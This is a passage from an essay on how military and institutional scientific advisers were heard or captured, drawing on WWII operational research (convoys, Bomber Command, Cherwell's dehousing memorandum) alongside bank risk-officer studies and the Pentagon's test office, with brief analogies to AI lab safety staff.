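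The delay may have been much longer than those weeks. David Waters, a historian on the naval staff after the war, found that in 1918 Mediterranean convoys had lost ships at twice the rate of Atlantic convoys. He puzzled over this for years, until a scientist in the same building told him that the loss rate varies inversely with convoy size. Waters checked and found that the Atlantic convoys had averaged fifteen ships and the Mediterranean ones seven and a half. The figures had apparently been in the basement below Blackett's team. In *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, Waters (2023) argues that Blackett could have used them to establish the rule within hours, early in 1942 instead of in 1943.

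Even if the rule had been found sooner, it might not have persuaded anyone. Waters also found a mathematical analysis of convoy defence by an engineer in the naval reserve, which the navy had printed early in 1918 and ignored. Even Blackett's success did not last. Waters recalled a BBC lecture after the war in which a scientist said the advantages of large convoys were now common knowledge, while officials in Whitehall were again arguing about convoy size.

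### Other changes in the spring of 1943

Losses fell dramatically after Blackett gave his advice, as McCue writes, but much else changed that spring. In January 1943, North Atlantic convoys averaged only 33 merchant ships and 6.9 escorts, according to the tables in *Convoys*. In March, two convoys lost twenty-two ships between them, although *Numbers are Essential* describes both convoys' escorts as well equipped with modern radar and direction-finders. The heavy losses stopped when long-range aircraft and more warships arrived.

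Over a few days in early May, U-boats sank twelve ships from convoy ONS5 but lost seven of their own, and their commander, Karl Dönitz, regarded the battle as a defeat. The convoy had set out with forty-two merchant ships, close to the size the Admiralty had always preferred. Its escorts could find U-boats in thick fog using radar that the U-boats could not detect. The Allies sank forty-two U-boats that month, and Dönitz temporarily withdrew the rest. Lloyd and colleagues attribute the victory to years of improvement in escort numbers, weapons, training and air cover.

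Air cover alone made a large difference. Between August and December 1942, convoys in contact with U-boats lost 0.60 ships a day with air cover and 1.75 without it. Larger convoys probably saved ships from then on, but they did not turn the battle. The evidence that Blackett's team changed the decision is stronger than the evidence of what the decision achieved, because the Admiralty had a known limit of sixty ships and dropped it after hearing the team's case.

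### Schonland at Montgomery's headquarters

Late in 1943, General Bernard Montgomery was about to take command of 21st Army Group, the British and Canadian force that would land in Normandy the following June. The War Office's scientific adviser, Charles Ellis, asked him whether he would like a small team of scientists to observe his battles. Montgomery is said to have replied, "I observe my own battles." He nevertheless accepted a scientific adviser, the South African physicist Basil Schonland, who joined his headquarters in April 1944.

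In *Working with Montgomery*, written in 1951, Schonland (2006) says he hardly ever saw Montgomery. The staff took their advice to the chief of staff, Freddie de Guingand, who took responsibility for acting on it. In practice, Schonland was de Guingand's adviser. Schonland had served on the Western Front in the First World War, and thought that without military experience he would have been "simply a dressed-up civilian".

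He held the rank of brigadier, like the heads of intelligence and operations, and ate with them. He thought a lower rank would have made the work almost impossible, and a higher one would have distanced him from the people he had to persuade. He could not do the job properly until they dropped their polite reserve and called him by his first name or a nickname.

Schonland also won the officers' confidence by answering their questions, which he called conundrums. Intelligence officers had heard that the Germans might electrify the sea off the landing beaches with cables from local power stations. Schonland consulted a physiologist, did a simple calculation and told them it was impossible. Later they asked whether German rockets were hitting Lille so accurately that an agent in the city must be directing them. He said yes, and they found the agent. His answers were short, and officers could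 see for themselves that some were right.

Schonland kept his demands on the headquarters small as well. He surprised its officers by asking for only an assistant, a clerk and a driver. This left more space for fighting soldiers and showed that he was not trying to enlarge his own department. Shortly before D-Day, an eminent scientist offered to write every battalion and tank commander a booklet on the villages, woods and quarries they would pass through. Schonland blocked the plan on the advice of the head of intelligence, because commanders in battle would have no time to use the booklet.

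His judgement sometimes failed. He once called a high-level conference about clearing minefields by dropping strings of small bombs from low-flying aircraft. The air commander heatedly pointed out that they would probably lose one or two aircraft and several airmen for each minefield.

Schonland thought his biggest handicap was arriving so late. He learned the details of the invasion in mid-April, when the plans were nearly complete. He and his assistant could still test how bombing would affect the beaches, using American bombers on the east coast of England, and he thought the results were of considerable value. But nobody asked him until the build-up after the landings how amphibious trucks could find anchored ships in the dark. He believed infra-red devices would have worked if there had been time to develop them and train the crews.

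Timing and trust both helped a report gain attention in July 1944, after Bomber Command attacked Caen to help the army advance. Two members of the army's ORS, Michael Swann and H. A. Sargeaunt, studied the results on their own initiative and found that the bombing had made little difference to the battle. Copp describes how Schonland, who was by then in France, brought the report to de Guingand's attention. The section received orders to study every later attack by heavy bombers.

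The scientists thought they had less influence than this suggests. The section's final account says that many of its ideas lay in reports nobody read, and that the section needed a senior officer to get them tried. Schonland, who had left in November 1944, called the account too gloomy and insisted that the army had adopted many of the ideas, but he gave few examples.

### Rockets and tanks

In August 1944 German tanks attacked American troops near the French town of Mortain. The Second Tactical Air Force, which supported the British and Canadian armies, announced that its rocket-armed Typhoon fighter-bombers had been decisive in stopping them. The pilots claimed to have destroyed 89 tanks and probably another 56 tracked vehicles.

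The army's ORS and a rival team from the air force spent eight days searching the battlefield. They found only 43 tanks and 3 self-propelled guns. The army team borrowed a light aircraft to look for wrecks they might have missed, and found none. American ground troops had definitely destroyed nineteen of the tanks, and just seven showed signs of rocket hits. The Germans had abandoned another seven undamaged and destroyed four themselves. Around Falaise, where the German army had lost thousands of vehicles as it retreated, the scientists examined 171 armoured vehicles and found that bombs or rockets had hit eleven.

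The report on Mortain outraged the air force's headquarters. After one exchange, Schonland lost patience and remarked that, unless fairies had removed the missing tanks, it was time to accept the evidence. The air force then added a formal reply to the report, in which it accepted the facts but said that nobody should use them to recommend changes to weapons, tactics or doctrine.

The Mortain figures were unwelcome to air commanders, who had some reason to distrust a report by another service's scientists. But the figures should not have surprised them, because the air force's own research had already found that rockets were inaccurate. In real attacks made before D-Day, only one rocket in fifteen hit a viaduct 500 yards long. A study from June 1944 concluded that, even in the best conditions, an average pilot would be lucky to put his rockets inside a circle 150 yards across.

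The two sides also disagreed about what counted as success. Wrecks show what rockets hit, but not how many crews fled for fear of rockets. The army's scientists accepted that air attack might explain some of the abandoned tanks. Their report refuted the pilots' claims of tanks destroyed, but credited the air forces with a considerable effect on the German attack.

Schonland then negotiated an agreement for scientists from both services to investigate together. They produced four joint reports that autumn and winter and agreed on the evidence. In one, they estimated that it would take 44 sorties and 350 rockets to have an even chance of hitting a small gun position, or about one hit for every 500 rockets. They concluded that Typhoons supporting troops at close range were most useful for frightening the enemy and encouraging their own side. Copp does not show, however, that this agreement led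 the air force to rewrite its doctrine.

The Canadian artillery took bad news much better. When the section studied a large bombardment during the fighting for the Breskens Pocket, on the Dutch coast, it found that the shelling was far less accurate than anyone had suspected. R. A. Brownfield, First Canadian Army's senior artillery officer, was keen to use the research, and the scientists worked closely with his army until the end of the war. He could improve his gunners' aim without giving up a public claim of victory.

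### Experiments on taking advice

Psychologists study advice in the laboratory with the judge-adviser design. A participant, the judge, estimates something, such as the date of a historical event. The judge then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final answer. The weight of advice measures how far the judge moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

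If the judge first says 40, the adviser says 100 and the judge settles on 64, the judge has moved 24 of the 60 points towards the advice, so the weight is 0.4. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means the judge adopted it. When the judge and adviser are equally well informed and their errors are independent, it is usually best to average the two estimates, which gives a weight of 0.5.

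Bailey and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Weight of Advice in Decision-Making*, combined 129 datasets with more than 17,000 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. This means that, on average, people moved 39% of the way from their own first answer to the adviser's, so they used the advice but favoured their own view. Responses varied a lot around that average. Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, found that people often keep their own estimate or switch to the adviser's instead of combining them.

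Decision-makers give more weight to advisers who know more than they do. However, Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, found that people adjusted their opinions somewhat towards the advice even when the adviser was less experienced, perhaps because they did not like to reject help. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one. Schonland's minefield scheme was therefore a bigger risk to his standing than it may have seemed.

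Confidence is persuasive too, even when it is misplaced. *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) reports experiments in which confident but inaccurate advisers lost credibility when the people judging them could see their record. When the record was missing or cost money, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were accurate. This is a problem for advisers who report honest doubts about rare events. Examples include the engineers whose charts failed to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and the testers OpenAI overruled in 2025 who thought a ChatGPT update felt slightly off.

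Most of these experiments simply show the judge the advice, so they reveal little about unrequested advice. *Receiving Instrumental Support at Work* (Deelstra et al., 2003) comes closer to testing it. A colleague imposed help on temporary workers in a simulated office, and the workers generally reacted badly, but less so when they faced a problem they could not solve alone. The wartime scientists raised many of the best questions themselves, so they often had to offer help that nobody had sought. Air Marshal John Slessor, who led Coastal Command in 1943, objected when Blackett and Williams recommended sending bombers to hunt U-boats in the Bay of Biscay. He later wrote that scientists "must stick to their lasts" and that nobody could forecast a battle "by doing sums".

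Laboratory experiments are a poor guide to how much weight an admiral will give a scientist's advice. The person being advised in an experiment usually meets the adviser as a stranger, estimates one number and has little to lose, whereas an admiral has a service to defend and may have years to get to know the adviser. Many real decisions are also yes-or-no choices, where moving 39 per cent of the way towards the advice might not change the decision. The general tendencies are more likely to carry over than the exact figures, and some may be stronger in real organisations. See and colleagues (2011), in *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy*, found that people with more power were more confident in their own judgement and took less advice.

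### Engineers in British energy policy

For a 2025 study summarised in *Engineering advice and UK energy policy*, Lioté, Cooper and Strachan interviewed engineers embedded in British government departments and the policy teams those engineers support. They asked what made the advice credible and what made it usable.

Policy teams valued the engineers for knowing whether a proposal would work in practice. The engineers' credibility came more from professional judgement and thinking about whole systems than from abstract models. To make their advice usable, they had to explain it in terms relevant to policy, anticipate how officials would receive it and adapt to the department's habits. They also faced pressure to simplify or reframe problems to suit political priorities. Short time horizons, divisions between departments and narrow ideas of what counts as knowledge limited them too.

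Lioté and colleagues conclude that this translation makes engineering advice usable but leaves advisers less room to challenge prevailing assumptions or suggest alternatives. Their interviews help show how both sides see the relationship, but cannot establish how often the advice changed a policy or whether a blunter engineer would have achieved more. Swann and Sargeaunt faced a similar choice at Caen. They wrote diplomatically about the disorganisation and loss of morale that the bombing might have caused among the Germans, but kept the evidence of how little it had helped the attack in their report.

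## Who the adviser reports to

Swann and Sargeaunt were army scientists, so the air commanders whose bombing they criticised at Caen did not control their posts. At RAF Bomber Command, Basil Dickins and his ORS assessed the bombing for Harris, who had ordered it. The Ministry of Aircraft Production employed the ORS scientists, which gave them some formal independence, but in practice Dickins answered to Harris's senior air staff officer and later to Harris's deputy. He could also see Harris at any time, whereas Schonland hardly ever saw Montgomery.

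Some of the section's work reached outsiders. For example, the Zuckerman Archive's *OEMU. Reports received. Bomber Command operational Research Section* lists two papers on aircrew injury risk, held in the files of a Ministry of Home Security research unit. But Harris decided how the command flew, and if he disliked a finding, Dickins had no obvious person to take it to next.

### The Butt report

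In April 1940 the command concluded that its average crew could not be relied on to identify a target at night except in the very best visibility. Days later, the Air Ministry told it to concentrate on night operations anyway, because daytime losses were too high. By the summer of 1941, reconnaissance photographs showed that some oil plants the command claimed to have disabled were still working.

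Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, then bypassed the command. He asked David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, to compare the crews' claims with about 650 photographs taken during night raids in June and July. An aircraft counted as having reached its target if it came within five miles. Butt's report began to circulate on 18 August.

According to Gordon's review of Randall Wakelam's book *The Science of Bombing*, about two-thirds of crews claimed to have attacked their target. Only one in three of those had come within five miles of it, or about 22 per cent of all the aircraft sent. The proportion was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen in thick haze. Even these figures were generous, because a circle of that radius covers about 79 square miles, and a crew could bomb open country inside it and still count as successful.

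Many senior officers rejected the report. They could point out that the weather had been poor and that the photographs covered only about a tenth of the command's sorties. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, raised such objections himself, but on 11 September he recommended to Churchill that Bomber Command should have an ORS. It was formed a week later.

The Butt report may only have hastened the creation of Bomber Command's operational research section. Sir Richard Peirse, who led the command before Harris, had already asked for one in August, modelled on those at Fighter and Coastal Commands, and Dickins had been writing monthly reports on enemy night tactics for a year. The Butt report's clearer effect was to bring the failure to the attention of the prime minister, who was alarmed and pressed Portal about it. The RAF then had to answer to the prime minister, who could cut its share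 of the war effort.

Britain could respond to the finding that its bombers could not find factories by improving their navigation, building fewer of them or choosing larger targets. In February 1942 the Air Ministry ordered Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of the German population, especially industrial workers. Wakelam (2011), in *Bomber Harris and Precision Bombing*, lists navigation problems among the reasons for that order. Cherwell soon supported the order with a memorandum.

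### Dyson's account

Dyson joined Dickins's section in July 1943, aged nineteen, to work on bomber losses. *A Failure of Intelligence* (Dyson, 2006) explains Dickins's caution by comparing him with Blackett. Blackett was a famous scientist with a safe university post, so he could threaten to resign if the navy ignored him. He had also served as a naval officer, and the admirals respected him. Dickins was a civil servant whose career, in Dyson's view, depended on pleasing Harris.

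*Opinions from inside the Operational Research Section of Bomber Command*, a set of extracts from Dyson's 1979 memoir, contains his most specific charge. He was in Dickins's office when a sergeant brought in a map of where the bombs had fallen in a raid on Frankfurt, with the usual three-mile circle around the aiming point. Dickins remarked on how few bombs were inside the circle and told her to change it to a five-mile one before the map went to Harris.

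If the circles showed distance from the aiming point, the new one covered almost 2.8 times the area of the old one. Butt had also used five miles, so the larger circle was an acceptable measure in itself. But Dickins switched to it after seeing the result, which would have made it harder for Harris to compare Frankfurt with earlier raids.

Dyson and his immediate chief, Reuben Smeed, also wanted to remove two gun turrets from each heavy bomber. They thought the lighter, more streamlined aircraft would fly 50 miles an hour faster and spend much less time over Germany. The crew would fall from seven to five, so two fewer men would be lost with each bomber even if the loss rate stayed the same. Their main argument was that gunners rarely saw the fighters that shot them down. Men who had escaped from occupied Europe mostly told Smeed they had seen no fighter before the shells hit.

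The proposal was plausible but needed a trial, because the guns may have discouraged some German pilots from coming close, and the gunners also kept a look-out. According to Dyson, Dickins never had the courage to press the idea with Harris, who "might even have listened".

The section did question how the gunners fought. It found that 2,000 rounds were enough for the rear turret in 99 per cent of combats, and recommended carrying 3,000, although there was room for 10,000. It also told the command that No. 5 Group had increased its risk of attack by encouraging its gunners to fire first. Neither finding required Harris to accept that the turrets were useless.

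Dyson's study of experience was more directly unwelcome. The command told crews that their chances would improve once they had survived a few operations, which helped morale when only about a quarter of crews completed a tour of thirty. To test this, Dyson had to compare crews flying the same type of aircraft on the same raid. Suppose 100 Lancasters attack Berlin, 40 of them with experienced crews, and five do not return. If experience makes no difference, on average two of the five lost crews should be experienced. Dyson worked out this expected number for each raid and type of aircraft, subtracted it from the actual number, and added up the differences. A total far enough below zero to rule out chance would have meant that experience saved lives, but he found no such effect.

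The command never accepted this, although it had acted on an earlier study that found the opposite. After heavy losses of Halifax bombers in autumn 1942, the section looked at the records of missing pilots. Those with fewer than three introductory trips had lasted about two operations against main targets, while those with six had lasted about eight. The study left out pilots who survived, so it could not show how much safer the experienced ones were. The command nevertheless gave all new Halifax pilots more practice.

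Both studies may have been right for their time. Dyson accepted that experience had helped in 1942, but thought it had stopped helping by 1944 because German fighters now carried upward-firing guns and could attack from underneath, where even an expert crew would not see them. He blamed himself and his colleagues for failing to investigate why experience had stopped helping. Harris cannot be held responsible for a danger that his scientists did not report to him.

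### The Lancaster's escape hatch

The section also found that, among the crews of missing bombers, 11 per cent of the men in Lancasters had survived to become prisoners, compared with 17 per cent in Stirlings and 29 per cent in Halifaxes. If Lancaster crews had survived as often as Halifax crews, another 126 men would have lived for every 100 seven-man Lancasters lost.

Dyson's memoir gives somewhat different figures, with escape rates of about 15 per cent for Lancasters, 25 per cent for Halifaxes and Stirlings, and 50 per cent for American bombers. The Americans flew by day, when crews had more warning and could see the way out. Daylight could not explain the gap between the Lancaster and the Halifax, which both flew by night. Dyson's colleague Mike O'Loughlin blamed the Lancaster's escape hatch, which was 22 inches wide, two inches narrower than the Halifax's. Men had to get through it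 in the dark, wearing bulky flying suits and parachute harnesses, while the aircraft fell out of control.

The hatch was probably only part of the explanation. The Air Ministry history also mentions the Lancaster's narrow fuselage and poor rear exit. The aircraft may have been more likely to break up in the air, and its crews flew higher, where they would struggle after taking off their oxygen masks.

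The section acknowledged the problem and suggested adding a hatch in the rear floor and redesigning the existing hatches so that they would not jam. Dyson gives two accounts of what happened next, which are consistent only if any change came too late to matter. In 1979 he wrote that O'Loughlin "ultimately" won a larger hatch after two years, but in 1998 he told Web of Stories that his friend never succeeded before the end of the war.

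His accounts also differ on the upward-firing guns. In the memoir, the section already had a theory that such guns explained the losses, but in the 2006 essay it did not know they existed. Dyson is a valuable witness to what he saw in the office, such as the Frankfurt map, but a weaker one to what Dickins told Harris, because he was a junior analyst and gives no sign of having attended their meetings.

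### Harris's replies in the archives

Wakelam, a historian and former air force officer, studied the command's files, which include the comments officers wrote on the section's reports as the reports went up to Harris. He argues that Harris and his staff relied on the scientists and often accepted their criticism.

In July 1942 the section reviewed twelve attacks on Essen. It reported that only the most determined crews fought through to the target, and that others might shy away from the defences. This was a delicate finding because the command publicly praised its crews' courage. The group captain in charge of operations found the paper "very sound" and thought it proved that the current methods did not work. Harris ordered the groups to study it and brief their crews from it before the next attack on Essen.

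The scientists kept reporting bad results. Early in 1943 they wrote that even expert crews sometimes failed to find the target. At the end of 1944 they studied six raids on German cities and judged that 37 per cent of the sorties had been ineffective. Bombs from the other sorties landed an average of 1,460 yards from the aiming point, almost a mile, though this was a large improvement on 2,550 yards a year earlier. These papers are hard to reconcile with Dyson's claim that Dickins told Harris only what he wanted to hear.

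Dickins also questioned Harris's tactics. In February 1944, as German fighters were finding the long bomber streams more and more easily, he sent Harris's deputy a paper calling for an overhaul. The section wanted the command to split its force into smaller ones or use widely separated routes, stop dropping markers that also guided the enemy, and make more diversionary attacks. Harris replied within about two weeks: "I agree. Most of this has already been in our minds".

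The change took longer than the reply suggests. The section had long worried about repetitive attacks, but according to the Air Ministry history, headquarters would not give up the old tactics until it had suffered several bad losses. The section shared the blame for the delay, because its maps of each raid had not shown how the German fighters moved. On 22 March the groups received a letter describing the new tactics. The command did not follow them two days later, when it lost 72 of the 791 bombers it sent to Berlin, or on 30 March, when it lost 95 of 795 on a raid to Nuremberg.

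Another of Wakelam's examples can support either side. On the last day of 1943, Harris asked his deputy for a paper on how Bomber Command could help with the invasion of France. He wanted to limit Bomber Command's part, so he asked for the paper to emphasise how ineffective heavy bombers were against small targets such as railways. The scientists then calculated that destroying a fifty-acre railway yard would take 110 sorties using Oboe, the most accurate radar aid, or well over 1,000 using the less accurate H2S. Harris used their figures to argue against the plan.

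Solly Zuckerman, the scientific adviser to the invasion's air commander, disagreed with Harris. The air commander wanted the railways bombed, so he and Harris each had a scientist whose analysis helped his case. The attacks went ahead. In June, Dickins's section reported that they had needed more bombs than it had estimated, and that four of eleven targets required further attacks. This supported some of Harris's doubts, but the other seven apparently needed no more bombing, so railways were not the "entirely unprofitable" target he had described. Commanders above both Harris and the air commander could compare the two analyses, which they could not have done if all the scientists had worked for Harris.

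### Which advice got through

Dickins wrote in his history of the section that Harris and his deputy gave the section their "fullest encouragement" and always welcomed frank advice, even when they had not asked for it. Kelly's History's *Operational Research in R.A.F. Bomber Command* dates his account to 1945.

He had an obvious interest in this version. Gordon criticises Wakelam's book for relying on it too heavily, and counts 21 references to it among the first 30 footnotes of one chapter. The Air Ministry history is not an independent check either, because it relies on the sections' own accounts. The wartime comments are better evidence because the officers wrote them at the time, for each other. However, they show only how Harris reacted to papers that Dickins sent him, so they can't show whether Dickins held any proposals back.

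The outcomes of particular proposals are more informative than either man's general verdict.

| Advice | What it required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Use a few aircraft with Oboe to mark targets for the rest | New equipment and tactics | The air staff backed it strongly, and it worked well in the Ruhr in 1943 |
| Fly in denser streams, despite the risk of collision | Crews had to overcome a fear | Harris ordered the streams to close up |
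| Stop weaving to avoid anti-aircraft fire over the target | Crews had to give up a habit | Harris, who already doubted its value, told all groups in May 1943 that it was pointless |
| Split the force and vary its routes | Harris had to change his tactics | He agreed after several heavy losses |
| Fill fuel tanks with nitrogen to prevent explosions | Changes to aircraft | The command demanded it in April 1943, but little had come of it by the end of the war |
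| Improve the Lancaster's escape hatches | Changes to aircraft | Any change came too late |
| Remove two gun turrets | Changes to aircraft and to the command's beliefs | By Dyson's account, Dickins did not press it |
| Recognise that experience no longer protected crews | The command had to withdraw a reassuring message | The command never accepted it |

Dickins proposed using Oboe to mark targets, and the section calculated that raids led by Oboe in the first half of 1943 were at least three times as effective as earlier ones, so Dyson was wrong to call him useless. Harris also did not simply reject unwelcome advice. His command wanted the nitrogen system, but it failed because trials and discussions dragged on and the first aircraft to carry it did not fly on operations until April 1944.

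But most of the advice that succeeded helped Harris do better what he already meant to do. The section did not study whether the command should be attacking cities at all. According to the Air Ministry history, the section left the choice of target systems alone, and a department of the Ministry of Home Security assessed the damage to the German economy. Dyson told Web of Stories that the command needed someone to tell it its basic strategy was wrong, and that nobody ever did.

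If Dickins had shown more courage, he might have won a hearing for the turret proposal. He probably still would not have ended the bombing of cities, which the Air Ministry had ordered and Harris believed in. Anyone who wanted to challenge that policy needed someone senior to Harris to read their work, as Churchill read Butt's.

### Risk officers in banks

Nobody can rerun the bombing campaign with Dickins reporting to someone else, but banks allow a rougher comparison. Many banks employ a chief risk officer to judge how much the bank could lose. Some of these officers report to the chief executive, whose plans they have to assess, and others report directly to the board of directors. AI labs have a similar choice about their safety staff.

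*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared American banks' share returns and return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better on both measures than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else, though this mostly meant that they lost less. More conventional signs of good governance, such as an independent board, did not predict better results.

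Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied about seventy of the largest American bank holding companies and built an index of the strength of each one's risk function. A company scored higher if it had a chief risk officer who was a senior executive, if that officer's pay was high compared with the chief executive's, and if the board's risk committee was experienced and active. Their main measure of a company's risk was tail risk, the average fall in its shares on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year.

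Companies that scored higher on the index before the crisis had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during it. From 1995 to 2010, companies with a higher score in one year also tended to have lower tail risk and higher profits relative to assets in the next. The index measures the officer's standing more than the reporting line, so the study supports Schonland's view of rank as much as it supports direct access to the board.

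Neither result proves that changing whom a risk officer reports to would make a bank safer. Banks might strengthen their risk functions because they expect trouble. Strong risk functions would then be more common in riskier banks and look less effective than they are. Measuring the risk function before the losses reduces this problem but does not remove it, because managers may foresee the losses.

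A bigger difficulty is that a cautious board might both give its risk officer direct access and refuse to buy risky mortgages. The bank would then do well in a crisis even if the board learned nothing from the officer. Following the same bank over time helps if its caution is constant, but not if a new chief executive changes both the lending and the reporting line. The studies make it more likely that independence and status matter, but they cannot show how much better an incautious bank would do if it changed only the risk officer's position.

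### The Pentagon's test office

An adviser who reports directly to the head of an organisation is also vulnerable to that person. In the American defence department, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The director needs the Senate's approval, reports directly to the secretary of defence and sends Congress an annual report. A major weapons programme generally cannot move to full production until the director has reported on its tests.

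In May 2025 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and stop using contractors. He cited an internal review that found redundant work not required by law, and argued that this work slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes properly. CNN reported that the order followed the office's decision to oversee testing of Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile-defence system. The timing makes retaliation plausible but does not prove it, because the administration was cutting staff across the government that spring.

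After Hegseth's order, about half as many people had to carry out the same legal duties. Congress had protected the director's right to report problems, but the secretary could still decide how many people the office had to look for them.

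## How advisers are captured

Unlike the Pentagon's test office, a captured adviser may keep all their staff and money. Capture can happen in four ways. The client may pick the question, as Harris did when he asked for a paper emphasising how badly heavy bombers hit small targets. The client may pay for the answer, as NASA paid the contractor whose managers approved the Challenger launch. The adviser's career or savings may depend on the project, as they do for AI lab staff who own shares in their employer. Or the adviser may come to share the project's assumptions and no longer think to test them. Advisers who give in to pressure over money or promotion often know it, but those who share the project's assumptions can feel completely independent, so protecting their pay and posts will not help.

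### Cherwell's arithmetic

Lord Cherwell was an unlikely candidate for capture. He answered to Churchill, not to Bomber Command, and he had commissioned the Butt report, which embarrassed the command. But on 30 March 1942, seven months after that report, he sent Churchill what became known as the "dehousing" memorandum, which argued that the same bombers could break German morale by destroying people's homes.

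Cherwell expected each new bomber to fly about fourteen operations in its lifetime and to carry about three tons of bombs each time, or roughly 40 tons in all. Studies of German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other places suggested that one ton of bombs on a built-up area demolished 20 to 40 homes and put 100 to 200 people out of them. Britain planned to build about 10,000 heavy bombers by the middle of 1943. If half of their bombs fell on built-up areas, the number of people made homeless would be:

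10,000 bombers × 40 tons × ½ × 100 to 200 people = 20 to 40 million

About 22 million Germans lived in the 58 towns with more than 100,000 people. Cherwell concluded that the great majority of them, about a third of all Germans, would lose their homes. He added that people seemed to mind losing their homes more than the death of friends or even relatives. People in Hull had shown signs of strain after the city lost only a tenth of its houses, and he expected bombing to do ten times as much harm to each German town. He had little doubt that this "would break the spirit of the people".

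The multiplication is correct, but it counts some homes twice, because later bombs would often fall on streets that were already destroyed. If the bombs fell at random across the towns, the share of people losing their homes would be 1 − e<sup>−d</sup>, where d is Cherwell's total divided by the 22 million inhabitants. His figures make d between 0.9 and 1.8, so 60 to 84 per cent of people would lose their homes. That is still a majority, so his conclusion depended much more on the accuracy of his inputs than on the double counting.

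Henry Tizard, who had led the committee behind Britain's radar, wrote to Cherwell on 15 April to question his figures. He expected 7,000 bombers, not 10,000, and at most a quarter of the bombs to land on target. With those two changes, the same multiplication gives 7 to 14 million people, about a third of Cherwell's total. Allowing for bombs that hit ruins lowers this to 6 to 10 million, less than half of the towns' population. Tizard also pointed out that the new navigational aids would not be ready until 1943, and warned that the War Cabinet might make the wrong decision if it relied on the memorandum.

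Events that week supported him. Cherwell had written that large towns should be easy to find with modern equipment. On the nights of 14 and 15 April, Bomber Command attacked Dortmund using Gee, a new radio navigation system. According to the Government of Canada's official history, most crews from one Canadian squadron could not identify the target area with any certainty. On the first night, when the cloud was not especially thick, a pilot from another squadron claimed only that his bombs had "dropped over Germany".

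Blackett, by then at the Admiralty, also thought the estimate was far too high. C. P. Snow, a novelist and wartime official, wrote in *Science and Government* (1961) that Tizard thought Cherwell's estimate of the houses destroyed was five times too high, that Blackett thought it was six times too high, and that a survey after the war showed it was ten times too high.

### What the survey of Hull and Birmingham found

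Cherwell's figures for British towns came from a study by the physicist J. D. Bernal and Solly Zuckerman, who later advised the air commander for the invasion of France. Cherwell sent the researchers questions and used their answers. Their own report, the Hull and Birmingham survey, appeared on 8 April, nine days after his memorandum. They had found anxiety after the raids, but no mass antisocial behaviour and "no measurable effect on the health of either town".

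Bernal and Zuckerman supplied the number of homes that a ton of bombs destroys, but their findings did not support the claim that losing those homes breaks morale. Because Cherwell chose the questions, he could use their measurements and leave out their conclusion. They could have answered every question honestly and still lent their authority to an argument that their own evidence undermined.

He had offered Hull as evidence that morale would break, but the people who studied Hull did not find that it had. Their survey did not prove him wrong about Germany, though, because he was proposing much heavier bombing than Hull had suffered. People who coped with losing a tenth of their town's houses might not have coped with losing most of them.

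### Why the memorandum prevailed

Cherwell told Tizard that he had done the calculation for the prime minister's benefit, not as statistical analysis, and that the effects would be catastrophic even if the real numbers were different. This made the estimate very hard to refute, because he would keep his conclusion even if the number was wrong. The historian Max Hastings thought the two sides were really arguing about whether bombing was the best use of Britain's resources, not whether it could flatten Germany. Cherwell's calculation could not settle that question, because it did not compare bombers with anything else Britain might build.

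Cherwell's critics had interests too. Blackett worked for the Admiralty, which wanted long-range aircraft for the Atlantic, so the air force could dismiss his figures as biased as easily as the navy could dismiss Cherwell's.

The memorandum also arrived when the RAF needed it. Other services wanted the bombers' share of the war effort, and the physiologist A. V. Hill told the House of Commons that most British bombs "hit nothing of importance". Portal and Sir Archibald Sinclair, the air minister, were delighted with Cherwell's support, although they were unsure whether the bombers could achieve what he promised. The Cabinet asked a judge, John Singleton, to consider the competing views. He reported on 20 May that if Russia held out, he doubted Germany could stand twelve or eighteen months of intensified bombing. Britain had no army on the Continent and few other ways to attack Germany, so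 it was hard to argue for a smaller bomber force.

The Air Ministry ordered the attack on civilian morale on 14 February, more than six weeks before Cherwell's memorandum. Harris took over Bomber Command eight days after that order, and his crews burned much of the old centre of Lübeck two nights before Cherwell wrote. This sequence does not support Snow's claim that a bad calculation led to a bad policy. Snow, who admired Tizard, told the story as a contest between two scientists, which Cherwell won because he had Churchill's confidence, and said that people in Whitehall treated Tizard as a defeatist.

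The air staff had already done a similar calculation. In September 1941, after the Butt report, they used the damage to British cities to estimate that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German towns. Portal said that such a force could win the war in six months, but Churchill doubted it.

Kirby and Capey (1997), in *The area bombing of Germany in World War II*, conclude that the campaign was "validated in part by the misapplication of operational research". "Validated" fits the dates better than Snow's version because Cherwell's memorandum justified a policy that already existed. It probably also helped Bomber Command keep its aircraft while others were trying to take them. Singleton's report and the lack of alternatives were also reasons to continue the campaign, so nobody can say how much difference the memorandum made.

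Kirby and Capey also describe two occasions when Bomber Command had to switch from bombing cities to bombing more precise targets, for the war against the U-boats and for the invasion of France. They judge that civilian scientists' views were decisive both times. Scientists who disagreed with Harris could therefore win, at least when another part of the armed forces wanted the bombers for other targets.

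Cherwell was willing to expose Bomber Command's failures but not to question its purpose. He responded to the Butt report by looking for a target that crews could not miss, and he still believed that bombing would win the war if it was heavy enough. Neither payment nor ambition explains this mistake very well.

### How Boeing's employees certified its aircraft

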